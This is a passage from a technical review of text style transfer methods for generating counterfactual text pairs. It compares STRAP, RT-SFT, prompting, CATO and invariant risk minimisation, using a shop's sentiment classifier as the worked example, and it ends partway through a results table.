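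Krishna and colleagues left sentiment out of their tests because changing it changes the meaning. Their method would also struggle to change sentiment. A good paraphrase of "Terrible boots" is still negative, but an inverse paraphraser for positive reviews is trained only on positive paraphrases, so it never learns to reverse an opinion. The shop could use this design for formality, dialect or authorship, but for sentiment it would need a normaliser that also removes the reviewer's opinion.

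### RT-SFT: normalising by translation

Machine translation can do the paraphraser's job. A general-purpose translation system mostly keeps the content of a sentence but tends towards generic phrasing, so translating a sentence into another language and back strips much of its style. In *RT-SFT*, Liu and Koehn turn this into a full rewriter:

1. **Train the translators.** They train systems between English and Chinese on 241 million sentence pairs, and between English and German on 1.13 billion.
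2. **Make synthetic pairs.** Every sentence in the target collection goes through Chinese and back, and separately through German and back. Each round trip gives a pair with the generic version as input and the original as the correct output.
3. **Fine-tune a language model.** Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learns to turn the generic versions into the originals. The training method, LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.
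4. **Translate the test input too.** A new text makes the same round trip before it reaches the restyler, so that it resembles the restyler's training inputs.

Some versions also put example pairs in the prompt, during both training and inference. To find relevant pairs for a new text, the system drafts a rewrite, then searches the target collection for sentences similar to the draft. Another version also adds a list of preferred terms and names.

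Liu and Koehn tested four target styles: expert medical writing, Shakespearean English, formal English and non-toxic text. One baseline prompts the same Llama model with five retrieved examples and no fine-tuning. Another, automatic post-editing, uses the synthetic pairs to train a translation model instead of a large language model. Each cell below gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier judged to be in the requested style, followed by the BLEU overlap with a reference text in that style.

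| Method | Medical | Shakespeare | Formal | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 10.7 / 14.0 | 0.9 / 15.4 | 14.9 / 16.5 | 1.2 / 20.0 |
| Prompting, five examples | 39.6 / 9.6 | 77.1 / 12.8 | 52.1 / 19.3 | 79.2 / 21.4 |
| Automatic post-editing | 67.2 / 12.2 | 69.3 / 11.9 | 43.5 / 17.7 | 72.0 / 17.4 |
| RT-SFT, no examples | 70.6 / 11.3 | 84.1 / 11.5 | 59.1 / 21.3 | 82.0 / 18.4 |
| RT-SFT, five relevant examples | 78.2 / 13.5 | 83.9 / 14.8 | 64.4 / 24.3 | 93.1 / 19.4 |
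| RT-SFT, examples and term list | 76.3 / 13.8 | 84.2 / 17.4 | 61.2 / 24.2 | 91.2 / 19.9 |
| The same, test input not translated | 67.1 / 14.6 | 73.1 / 18.7 | 55.6 / 26.6 | 90.2 / 20.2 |

Fine-tuning beat prompting on style in all four cases, even without examples. The gap was 31 points for medical writing but only 3 for non-toxic text, where Liu and Koehn note that a small change in wording is often enough. The evidence that meaning was preserved is weaker. Both scores are automatic, each result comes from a single run, and on medical text the unchanged input has a higher BLEU score than any system that translates its input.

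The last two rows use the same fine-tuned model. Translating the test input raised style accuracy by 1 to 11 points and lowered BLEU in every style. Someone who wants convincing Shakespearean text should probably translate first. For counterfactual pairs, I expect skipping translation to be better when the output still has the target style without it, as with non-toxic text, because every detail lost in translation becomes another difference between the two versions.

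### What normalising and restyling change

A normaliser has no information about which signal the shop chose, so it removes slang, rhythm, dialect and the reviewer's personal habits along with informality. In Pearl's procedure, the abduction step should carry those habits over into the counterfactual as part of the background, but here they are lost before the rewriting begins.

The restyler adds whatever is typical of its target collection. If the formal reviews are also long and use British spelling, the round trip may remove both features, and the restyler learns to restore them. The classifier's score then reflects formality, spelling and length together.

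STRAP can change facts either when it normalises a sentence by paraphrasing it or when it restyles the paraphrase. "The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon" lost the carbon in the paraphrase and came out as "Machine made of straw." In a sentence about classes at Ray Hubbard, the paraphrase kept the name, but the Shakespearean restyler moved the classes to "the house of the Dukedom". Saving the paraphrase helps to identify which step caused an error.

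Skipping normalisation at test time avoids some of this but may keep the old style. When Krishna and colleagues fed original sentences straight to STRAP's restyler, accuracy on formality fell from 67.7% to 27.5%, while similarity in meaning rose from 72.5 to 78.5. Accuracy fell much less for RT-SFT, perhaps because its restyler is a larger model that can already do the task.

### Controlling how strongly the signal changes

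Most rewriters can target only two values, such as negative and positive. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, trained one to target any of five sentiment levels, taken from Yelp star ratings, or any of four levels of reading difficulty.

Gu and colleagues first created synthetic pairs by using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each text at the other levels. A classifier trained on the unpaired collections checked each result. If the level was wrong, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the text again, up to ten times. They then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Flan-T5-large, on the pairs that passed.

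Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, has three layers:

R = 0.5 R_sent + 0.3 R_lex + 0.2 R_cons.

- **R_sent** looks at the whole text. For sentiment, it is the classifier's probability for the requested level. For reading difficulty, it is highest at the target score and falls off on either side along a bell curve.
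- **R_lex** looks at vocabulary. It compares the tf-idf vector v̂ of the output with the vector v_j of each level's collection, and rewards an output that is closer to the requested level s than to the others: R_lex = exp(sim(v̂, v_s)/T) / Σ_j exp(sim(v̂, v_j)/T). The constant T controls how sharply it favours the closest level.
- **R_cons** rewards similarity in meaning. It matches each word of the output to the most similar word of the input and averages the similarities.

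The vocabulary reward carries the old risk. If the shop's five-star reviews are mostly about books, "novel" belongs to five-star vocabulary.

For reading difficulty, prompted GPT-4o-mini missed the target by an average of 15.4 points on the Flesch scale, which runs from about 0 (hard) to 100 (easy). Fine-tuning reduced the gap to 8.8 points, and reinforcement learning with all three rewards reduced it to 5.9. On sentiment, GPT-4o-mini missed by 0.31 stars and the fine-tuned model by 0.22. Gu and colleagues report that using all three rewards narrowed the sentiment gap slightly further, but they made a subtraction error. Outputs that average 4.9374 stars miss a target of 5 by 0.0626, not 0.0374. After correction, the gap with all three rewards is 0.22, the same as with fine-tuning alone, though the outputs overlap more with the input.

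The comparison also favours the trained models, because they learned from the same kind of score used to evaluate them and because GPT-4o-mini got only a one-line instruction in the test. The instructions for making the training pairs were much more detailed.

Graded versions can reveal a pattern that a pair would miss. Suppose the shop's classifier scores five versions of the boot review, from one star to five, at 0.45, 0.62, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.50. Sentiment moves the score by up to 0.35, because the classifier gives moderate reviews higher scores, but a test using only the one-star and five-star versions would show a difference of just 0.05. Graded versions can also show whether a score rises steadily or jumps at one point.

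The levels need checking, however. With the full reward, requests for one to five stars produced averages of 1.21, 2.32, 3.37, 4.15 and 4.94, so the steps are uneven. Plotting the classifier's score against the measured level is safer than using the requested one. Other features of the text can also change with the level. Versions of one restaurant review grew longer as they became harder to read, and the college-level version replaced the advice to order a pitcher of beer with "reserve a pitcher of lager".

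### Naming the signal in a prompt

A large language model can change a review's style by following an instruction. The shop can write "make this review more positive" without collecting any positive reviews, so the correlation between praise and books in the shop's data doesn't affect the rewrite. But the model's interpretation of "positive" still comes from its training data, which has its own correlations.

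Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, prompted language models to rewrite text in arbitrary styles. When given only an instruction, the model LaMDA produced no usable rewrite in 25.4% of cases, sometimes complimenting the user's writing instead. Putting several unrelated rewrites before the request, such as making one sentence scarier and another about clowns, reduced failures to 0.6%. The same examples worked for any new instruction.

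They also compared four wordings of the sentiment instruction. These are the results for the version of LaMDA trained on dialogue:

| Instruction | Requested sentiment | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| more positive / negative | 90.5% | 10.4 |
| more cheerful / miserable | 88.8% | 11.4 |
| happier / sadder | 85.9% | 9.6 |
| more optimistic / pessimistic | 85.8% | 10.2 |

Reif and colleagues considered the four comparable. By these scores they are, but a sentiment classifier can't tell whether two instructions produce the same edit. Take "Terrible boots. Two weeks of rain and my feet were soaked." Here is what each instruction might reasonably produce:

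- **More positive:** "Great boots. Two weeks of rain and my feet stayed dry."
- **More cheerful:** "Terrible boots, ha! Two weeks of rain and my feet were swimming."
- **More optimistic:** "Terrible boots so far. Two weeks of rain and my feet were soaked, but some wax should fix that."

Only the first reverses the verdict. The second changes the reviewer's mood, and the third changes their expectations and adds advice. If the shop's signal is overall sentiment towards the product, the last two are the wrong edits.

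The first still doesn't specify what should happen to the leak. In the instruction for their training pairs, Gu and colleagues asked the model to keep aspects like food and service but adjust their descriptions to match the rating, which fixes the topic and lets the finding change. A shop that wants the leak to stay could write: "Reverse the reviewer's overall verdict. Keep every fact about the product, its use and its size, and keep the length." The instruction then serves as the specification, including what is free to change.

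Small choices in a prompt also matter. *LLM-Based Text Style Transfer* (Toshevska and Gievska, 2025) reviews evidence that naming both the old and the new value works better than naming only the new one. This "contrastive" form comes from *Prompt-and-Rerank* (2022), which showed that even GPT-2 could rewrite text without further training if a scoring step chose the best of several attempts. Automatic searches for better prompts are less suitable here, because a prompt they find may score well but not tell a reader which edit it is meant to produce. For sentiment, one search arrived at "Parameters Comparison)= (Compare either".

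### Changes nobody asked for

A language model's rewrites also reflect its own stylistic tendencies. When Reif and colleagues asked their model only to paraphrase, raters still found the results more formal and more melodramatic. Its rewrites in various styles averaged 107 characters, compared with 82 for people's rewrites and 66 for the originals.

In one example, the original sentence is "ever since joes has changed hands it's just gotten worse and worse". A person changed "worse and worse" to "better and better". The model generated a sentence in which "the establishment has continued to provide excellent service" and had kept getting better under its new owners. This has the right sentiment, but it is also more formal, omits the name of the place and adds a claim about service. If a classifier scored it higher, any of these changes could be the reason.

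Those models were from 2021, and current ones follow instructions far better. But habits may have persisted because instruction training seems to give a model a default style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares model-written English with human text, and the best result came from a base version of Llama 3.1, without instruction training. This result is about generating text rather than rewriting it.

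Several measures reduce the damage. The shop can use the prompt to forbid additions and set a length. It can also ask for many candidates and keep the one closest to the original. With 16 candidates, Reif and colleagues raised BLEU from 10.4 to 40.6, though the share with the requested sentiment fell from 90.6% to 73.7%. Another option is to restrict the edit. Toshevska and Gievska describe a system in which the model scores each word for style and then rewrites only the high-scoring ones, which preserves much more of the input. Comparing two rewrites with each other can partly cancel the remaining damage during measurement.

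### Prompted against trained systems

The best recent test of a strong prompted model comes from Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorMix*. The task was to rewrite literary sentences in the style of a particular author, given 16 short samples of that author's work. GPT-5.1 received the samples in its prompt. AuthorMix instead trains a small add-on to Llama-3.1-8B for each of several well-documented authors, then learns how much of each to use in every layer of the model to imitate a new one. Raters judged 50 sentences per system:

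| System | Meaning (0–2) | Style | Fluency (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 1.51 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| AuthorMix | 1.61 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| STYLL (neutralises the input first) | 1.27 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| ASTRAPOP (neutralises the input first) | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| TinyStyler (edits the input directly) | 1.13 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.1 kept the meaning about as well as AuthorMix, with no statistically significant difference, but was worse at style. The raters agreed only slightly on style, and their judgements did not correlate with the automatic style score, so the style ratings warrant some caution.

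In the table, both systems that neutralise the input lost more meaning than AuthorMix, which uses neutral text in training but edits the original directly. Thillainathan and colleagues attribute this to the neutral step. One of their examples makes that plausible, since '"I want to tell you something," I said' became "The speaker expressed a desire to convey information". But TinyStyler skips that step and still kept less meaning than STYLL, so neutralising can't be the whole explanation.

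Together with the results for RT-SFT and intensity control, this suggests that training helps most when a style is easier to show than to describe, such as an author's voice or the conventions of medical writing. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) found the same for a conversational tone, with as few as 100 training samples, although its models wrote replies instead of rewriting texts. None of these studies tested a prompted model newer than GPT-5.1, from November 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

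Sentiment is easy to describe, and preserving facts matters more to the shop than perfectly imitating positive reviewers, so I would start with a prompt that states the whole specification. If the volume makes that too expensive, the shop could filter the prompted rewrites and train a smaller model on them, as Gu and colleagues did, but the smaller model would also learn the larger model's tendencies.

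| Approach | Signals it suits | Data it needs | Likely off-target changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word editing | Those carried by particular words, such as sentiment in short reviews, politeness markers or product terms | Two labelled collections, or a word list | Swaps product words that are typical of one collection; leaves facts that clash with the new value |
| Trained rewriters (separate codes or back-translation) | Those spread through a sentence, such as tone, tense or authorship | Two labelled collections, often with hundreds of thousands of sentences | Changes whatever else differs between the collections, such as product category; separate codes also lose details |
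| Normalise and restyle | Manner of expression, such as formality, dialect or authorship, but not sentiment | One collection in the target style (about 19,000 to 130,000 sentences for RT-SFT) and a paraphraser or translation system | Erases the writer's own habits; adds other features of the target collection; drops details along the way |
| Prompting | Anything one can describe precisely, including sentiment with certain facts held fixed | A capable language model and perhaps a few examples | Makes text longer, more formal or more dramatic; adds claims |

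## Separating the chosen signal from correlated attributes

A rewriter trained on the shop's reviews may turn shoes into books because the two collections differ in product category as well as sentiment. The shop can remove the category difference before training, or keep the collections as they are and give the rewriter another way to separate sentiment from category.

### Balancing the collections

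Suppose a shop has 1,000 negative reviews, 800 about clothing and 200 about electronics, and 1,000 positive reviews, 200 about clothing and 800 about electronics. The simplest way to separate sentiment from product category is to match on category. The shop keeps all 200 negative electronics reviews and a random 200 of the 800 positive electronics reviews. It also keeps all 200 positive clothing reviews and a random 200 of the 800 negative clothing reviews. This leaves 400 negative and 400 positive reviews, each set split evenly between clothing and electronics, but discards 60% of the data.

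Weighting uses every review. To give the two categories equal shares of the negative collection, each clothing review gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each electronics review a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 200 electronics reviews now count for as much as the 800 clothing reviews, which makes any average noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted reviews that would give the same amount of noise:

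n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

The positive collection also has an effective sample of 640, by symmetry. Weighting therefore gives a larger effective sample than matching here, but both samples shrink sharply as the correlation grows. If the shares were 99% and 1%, matching would keep 20 reviews from each collection, and weighting would give each an effective sample of about 40.

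Either method removes the imbalance that would otherwise force at least 60% of rewrites to change category. A rewriter could still swap the categories of equal numbers of clothing and electronics reviews, so it is safer to compare rewrites with real reviews within each category.

Balancing fails if a combination never occurs. If there are no positive clothing reviews, for example, there is nothing to match or weight. The shop could drop all clothing reviews from the training data, but then the rewriter wouldn't learn from any text about clothing. Empty combinations also become more common as the list of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, more than the number of reviews in either collection.

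Matching also fails for attributes that nobody recorded. Suppose the positive clothing reviews are mostly about expensive brands and the negative ones mostly about cheap brands. Matching on category leaves that difference in place, so a rewriter could learn to add a luxury brand whenever it adds praise.

### Rewriting with matched context

Recorded context can also show a rewriter which details belong to the signal. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization*, built a method called CATO on this idea and applied it to hospital notes. ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning data unlike the training data.)

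Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. A classifier that predicts a patient's condition from a note can therefore use the caregiver's writing style as a clue, but that clue fails at another hospital, where other people write the notes. The caregiver's style is the spurious signal, and a counterfactual note is what a different caregiver would have written about the same patient.

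Write Y for the condition, C for the caregiver and X for the note. Feder and colleagues assume that some part of the note, X*, contains everything relevant to Y and doesn't depend on who wrote it. They also assume that a classifier could recover X* from the note, and that only the relation between C and Y changes from one hospital to another. They prove that the best classifier for a hospital with randomly assigned caregivers then has the lowest worst-case error across all such hospitals. CATO imitates random assignment by generating a version of each note for every caregiver and minimising the average loss

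(1/NK) Σ_i Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂_i(c)), y_i).

There are N notes and K caregivers, h is the classifier, and x̂_i(c) is the estimate of what caregiver c would have written about patient i. Every version keeps the patient's original label y_i.

#### No unmeasured confounding

Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A rewriter that learned this caregiver's "style" from their notes alone might add a high reading to a healthy patient's note. CATO tries to prevent this with auxiliary data M, such as the patient's medications, lab results and vital signs. It assumes

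X(c) ⊥ C | M.

In words, take patients with the same recorded context. Knowing which caregiver a patient actually had gives no further information about what caregiver c would have written. This is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, and it makes the distribution of counterfactual notes computable from real ones:

P(X(c)) = Σ_m P(X | C = c, M = m) P(M = m).

The formula also works only if every caregiver has seen some patients of every kind m, so missing combinations are a problem here, as they are for balancing. The paper's formal assumption requires only that every m can occur, which is too weak, but its later discussion uses the stronger condition.

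The assumption would fail if a senior doctor took the patients who looked most unwell and nobody recorded how they looked. The assumption is at least as doubtful for the shop. Two people might buy the same boots in the same size, but only one might get a faulty pair. Their recorded contexts would be identical, but the fault would affect both the sentiment and what the reviewer has to report.

#### Matched examples and differences over time

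The formula describes notes as a group, and CATO needs a version for each patient. It has two ways to get one. The simpler way is to prompt a large language model:

1. Take a note and its context m, which includes the label.
2. Find notes by caregiver c about patients with a similar context.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the original note in the style of those examples.

To make a boot review positive, the shop would show the model positive reviews of similar boots instead of positive reviews in general, which are mostly about books. The model would be less likely to associate praise with books, though it could still copy a shoe size from an example.

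The other way adapts difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing changes over time in two groups. It represents each note as a list of numbers and uses an earlier note about the same patient:

x̂_i(c) = x_i,pre + ρ(c, m_i), where ρ(c, m_i) = x_j − x_j,pre.

Patient j has a similar context and the same initial caregiver as patient i, but caregiver c wrote j's discharge summary. Suppose one of the numbers is 2.0 in patient i's last progress note. For patient j, the same number falls from 3.0 in the progress note to 1.5 in the discharge summary. This change, ρ, is −1.5, so the estimate for patient i is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. Subtracting j's earlier note removes any stable difference between the two patients, but the method assumes that the change would have been the same for both.

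This estimate doesn't use patient i's actual discharge summary, so the counterfactual will leave out any complication that developed after the progress note and isn't in the auxiliary data. The result is also a list of numbers that nobody can read and check. That is enough to train a classifier that takes such numbers as input, but the shop wants readable reviews, and most of its customers never wrote an earlier text about the same purchase.

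#### Why generate notes instead of reweighting them?

Reweighting can also imitate random assignment. Each note gets the weight w = P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), so common pairings of condition and caregiver count for less. Feder and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error of a classifier h under random assignment. With probability at least 1 − δ, reweighting gives

error ≤ weighted training error + √(2d₂ log(1/δ)/N) + d_∞ log(1/δ)/N,

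and generated counterfactuals give

error ≤ augmented training error + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ_aug.

D is the average distance between the generated and true distributions of notes, and λ_aug is a remainder term that allows for the possibility that the best classifier differs between them. If the counterfactuals are perfect, neither term is needed.

The key term in the bound is d₂, which measures how strongly the label and the attribute depend on each other and should equal the mean squared weight. If condition and caregiver were related as sentiment and category were in the balancing example, d₂ would be 1.5625, or 1/0.64, which is the same loss of effective sample size as before. The formula printed in the paper swaps the two distributions and gives 1.36. In the extreme case where each condition has its own caregiver, the printed formula gives 2, but the correct value is infinite because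 reweighting can't work.

The advantage of generating notes therefore grows with the correlation, as d₂ rises from about 1.6 at 80/20 to 25 at 99/1. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that reweighting does that much worse. The generated notes add no new patients, only knowledge about how a note changes when the caregiver changes. If that knowledge is wrong, D stays large however many notes the hospital collects, while the error from reweighting keeps shrinking.

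Feder and colleagues tested this trade-off on synthetic data with eight attribute values, where they could compute the true counterfactuals and then corrupt them. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, augmentation outperformed the alternatives even when the edits made only about a fifth of the required change. With more data, reweighting outperformed augmentation that used these heavily corrupted edits.

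#### Results on notes and restaurant reviews

In the clinical tests, classifiers were trained on MIMIC-III, which contains over 2 million notes from one Boston hospital, and tested on notes from other institutions. For recognising clinical conditions, the difference-in-differences version raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. For finding leftover personal details in notes, it raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 66.9 to 71.9, compared with 70.0 for reweighting. Asking a language model for more examples without any matching gave an F1 of 66.5, slightly below the original 66.9, even though it was the best method on notes from the original hospital.

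The test of the matched-prompt version was partly artificial. Feder and colleagues selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with a good rating. They then had GPT-4 rewrite reviews using matched examples that differed in whether they mentioned food.

| Method | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, added correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
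| Rewriting in the style of a random review | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Rewriting in the style of a review with the same ratings | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO, matched prompts | 0.84 | 0.75 |

CATO did best, but it also added 2,537 reviews, compared with 1,000 and 926 for the other two kinds of rewriting, so some of its gain may come from the extra data. The example prompt in the appendix includes an instruction to match the comparison review's ratings, including the one for food, but none to add or remove mentions of food or to make the review more or less concise. The change in the signal therefore depends mostly on which examples GPT-4 is given.

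These experiments measure the classifier, not the quality of the rewrites, which is a problem if we want to use the pairs for testing. The appendix includes an invented discharge note and GPT-4's version in another doctor's style. The original describes a 58-year-old man with a history of hypertension and an abnormal chest X-ray. The rewrite is shorter and plainer, but it omits the hypertension and the X-ray. If the task were to detect hypertension, the label copied from the original would be wrong. If a terse doctor really would leave these facts out, then X* depends on the caregiver, but the method assumes the two are independent.

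### Several collections for each sentiment

Balancing and CATO both need examples of every combination of the chosen signal and the correlated attribute. *Text Style Transfer with Confounders*, by Shen and colleagues, addresses the case where no product category has both positive and negative reviews. It uses several collections of reviews for each sentiment. Negative clothing reviews and negative kitchen reviews differ in category but share a sentiment, so comparing them should show what the rewriter must leave unchanged.

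The method relies on *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 for training classifiers that keep working when conditions change. It starts from several datasets, called environments, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) gives the formal definition. A representation Φ of the text yields an invariant predictor if one classifier w on top of it is optimal in every environment at once:

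minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v R^e(v∘Φ) for every environment e.

R^e is the average loss in environment e. Solving this exactly is hard, so Shen and colleagues use a common approximation, in which Φ is the classifier's own output:

minimise Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The penalty is positive when multiplying the classifier's output by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in some environment, which means the classifier is too confident or not confident enough there.

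Their punctuation experiment shows how this works. Every negative sentence ends in a full stop. In one positive collection every sentence ends in an exclamation mark, while in the other 80% do and the rest end in full stops. If each positive collection is paired with an equal number of negative sentences, a sentence with a full stop is never positive in the first pairing but is positive with probability 0.2/1.2, about 17%, in the second. No single level of confidence is right for both, so relying on punctuation incurs a penalty. The word "terrible" should be about equally informative in the two pairings.

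#### Two classifiers

The *style classifier*, C_s, learns to predict sentiment across every pairing of a negative collection with a positive one. Each pairing is an environment, so two negative and two positive collections give four environments.

The *orthogonal classifier*, C_o, learns to tell the negative collections from the positive ones by anything except sentiment. To train it, Shen and colleagues divide all the sentences into those that C_s labels correctly and those it labels incorrectly. Words that lead C_s to label a sentence positive indicate a positive collection in the first group and a negative one in the second, so C_o can't use them consistently. If the positive reviews are about electronics, a word like "cable" indicates a positive collection in both groups, so C_o can use it.

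C_s should classify a successful rewrite of a negative shirt review as positive, but C_o should still classify it as coming from the negative collections.

#### Five losses

The rewriter M takes a sentence x from group y, where y is 0 or 1, and produces x̃ for the other group, 1 − y. Its training combines five losses:

- **Reconstruction:** L_rec = −log p_M(x | x, y). Given the original group, M should reproduce the sentence.
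- **Style:** L_Cs = −log p_Cs(1 − y | x̃). C_s should assign the rewrite to the other group.
- **Everything else:** L_Co = −log p_Co(y | x̃). C_o should still assign it to the original group.
- **Fluency and variety:** L_LM = −log p_L(x̃) + log p_M(x̃ | x, 1 − y). The language model L, trained on all the collections together, should find the rewrite likely, and M should not produce the same few sentences for every input.
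- **Back-translation:** L_BT = −log p_M(x | x̃, y). M should be able to recover the original from the rewrite.

In Shen's thesis, M trains on the reconstruction loss alone for one pass through the data, then on a weighted sum of the other four losses.

#### How often the rewriters changed the wrong thing

The category experiment used the Amazon collections described earlier (complaints about clothing and kitchen goods, praise for electronics and phone accessories), with 130,000 training sentences from each. Shen compared the full method with He and colleagues' back-translation model, the paraphraser STRAP, and two reduced versions of the method. One reduced version uses only C_s, and the other uses an ordinary classifier trained on the pooled data. All figures are percentages of test sentences.

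| Rewriter | Requested sentiment (punctuation test) | Changed punctuation | Requested sentiment (category test) | Judged to have changed category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRAP | 28.4 | 55.3 | 22.6 | 42.6 |
| He and colleagues | 82.2 | 95.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Ordinary classifier | 65.1 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 85.4 |
| C_s only | 70.4 | 94.5 | 78.0 | 63.6 |
| C_s and C_o | 84.3 | 2.3 | 79.9 | 49.1 |
| Unchanged input | 2.4 | 0 | 3.1 | 24.7 |

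C_s alone did almost nothing to prevent punctuation changes, perhaps because M had already learned to associate "positive" with exclamation marks during the reconstruction phase, and C_s put little pressure on it to unlearn this. Adding C_o reduced the changes from 94.5% to 2.3%.

The product category figures need adjusting because the classifier used to measure them was right on only 71.0% of real test sentences and labeled 24.7% of unchanged inputs as having changed category. If it errs as often on rewrites and its errors are spread evenly over the other three categories, the full method would have kept the category in roughly 64% of cases, against 21% for He and colleagues. Human judges rated 30.5% of the full method's outputs as successful on sentiment, content and fluency together, compared with 24.3% for He and colleagues and 11.8% for STRAP.

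In one of the better cases, the complaint about a tight shirt became "this shirt works just perfect . the sizing seems well ." The method also turned "very poor quality . crooked on one end ." into "very good quality . crooked on one end ." Shen counts the second edit as a failure because its second half is still negative. If the specification were to keep every fact about the product, the edit would be correct, though odd.

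C_o protects less of the text than it is meant to. It only has to distinguish the negative collections from the positive ones, and the negative collections include both clothing and kitchen goods. Replacing a shirt with a saucepan would therefore not increase L_Co. Changing "size 9" to "size 8" would not increase it either, if both sizes are equally common in the two groups. Only back-translation discourages such changes, and it does not penalize those that M can reverse.

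### What invariance can miss

In the category experiment, every positive review is about an electronic device or a phone accessory, and no negative review is. Whether a review is about one of these products therefore predicts the label perfectly in all four pairings, as sentiment does. A classifier that relied on this difference would satisfy the invariance condition, and the objective does not favour sentiment over it.

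C_s learned mostly about sentiment. Shen tested it on positive reviews of clothing and kitchen goods and negative reviews of electronics and phone accessories, so a classifier that only detected gadgets would always be wrong. C_s got the sentiment right 80.4% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the ordinary classifier. This may be because sentiment words are the same in every pairing, while recognising "gadgets" takes many different product words, each of which appears in only some of the pairings. The theory doesn't guarantee the same result with other reviews or classifiers. The punctuation experiment is different because the share of exclamation marks does vary.

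*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes both parts of this problem in general terms. Training environments may be too similar to show which features are unstable. And when there are several invariant predictors, the one that does best on the training environments can do badly on new ones.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments the method needs. In their model, a label y of +1 or −1 produces some stable features and some unstable ones:

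z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²I),  z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I).

The values μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e vary. The classifier receives only a mixture of the two kinds of feature. If the mixture is linear and there are unlimited data, IRM finds the best stable predictor when the number of environments E exceeds the number of unstable features d_e. When E ≤ d_e, IRM's solution relies on unstable features, and there is even a predictor that uses only those features and has a lower training loss than the best stable predictor.

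Four pairings would be enough for three unstable features, but product reviews surely contain far more, including brands, materials, sizes and the habits of different customer groups. The pairings also don't vary independently, because they come from only four collections.

For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can have almost no IRM penalty and match the best stable predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinary classifier in an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy falls to almost zero. They conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ordinary training in this setting.

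In the punctuation experiment, a neural classifier fitted the training sentences so well that its loss was close to zero, so the penalty had almost no effect. Shen had to switch to a weaker classifier based only on which words are present. Modern language models fit such data even more easily, so a stronger classifier could make this method work worse.

The non-linear theorem shows that a bad solution exists, but training may not find it. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* gives assumptions about the environments and the data under which an invariant predictor remains invariant in new environments. IRM also improved on ordinary training in CATO's clinical tests at other hospitals, though by less than CATO did. The standard is also lower for a rewriter, because C_s only has to give useful guidance on this shop's reviews. A few hundred reviews with unusual combinations, such as praise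 for shirts, are enough to test that.

### A causal model with a partly observed confounder

Hu and Li treat a rewrite as a counterfactual query, as described earlier, and their way of handling correlated attributes is to put them into the causal model. The model contains the text x, its sentiment a, a hidden confounder z, and a proxy c, which is something measurable that reflects the confounder:

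p(x, a, z, c) = p(x | a, z) p(a | z) p(c | z) p₀(z).

The confounder affects both the sentiment and the text. For a restaurant review, it might include the restaurant's popularity and the customer's tastes, which nobody can measure directly. The proxy might be the business category. Hu and Li assume that only about 1% to 5% of the reviews have category labels.

An encoder q infers z from a review, its sentiment, and its category if known. Training then maximises

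L = L_vae + γ_a L_cf-a + γ_z L_cf-z + γ_c L_cf-c.

The base objective rewards a z from which the model can reconstruct the review and predict its sentiment and category, and keeps z close to a standard normal distribution p₀:

L_vae = E_q[log p(x | a, z) + λ_a log p(a | z) + λ_c log p(c | z)] − λ_kl KL(q ‖ p₀).

On its own, this can produce a model that ignores a. The review already reveals its sentiment, so z can carry that information and the decoder has no need for a separate label. The other three terms therefore apply to the rewrite x′, which the model generates from z and the opposite sentiment a′:

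- **L_cf-a = E[f(x′, a′)]** rewards rewrites that a sentiment classifier f recognises as having the requested sentiment.
- **L_cf-z = −E[d(z′, z)]** penalises the distance d between the original z and the z′ that the encoder infers from the rewrite.
- **L_cf-c = E[log p(c | z′)]** requires z′ to predict the original category, for reviews with a category label.

The last two terms matter because f was trained on the same biased data. It correctly classified only 83% of a balanced test set, and it may treat restaurant words as signs of positive sentiment.

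#### Results on biased reviews

Hu and Li built a dataset of 510,000 short Yelp texts in which 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of reviews of other businesses were negative. They gave the model category labels for 10,000 of these texts, about 1,000 of which went against the trend. The test set was balanced. "Bias" in the table is the percentage of outputs whose category is the typical one for the requested sentiment, so 50% means no correlation. "Overlap" is the BLEU score with the input.

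| System | Requested sentiment | Bias | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward Controlled Generation | 44.1% | 68.4% | 77.7 |
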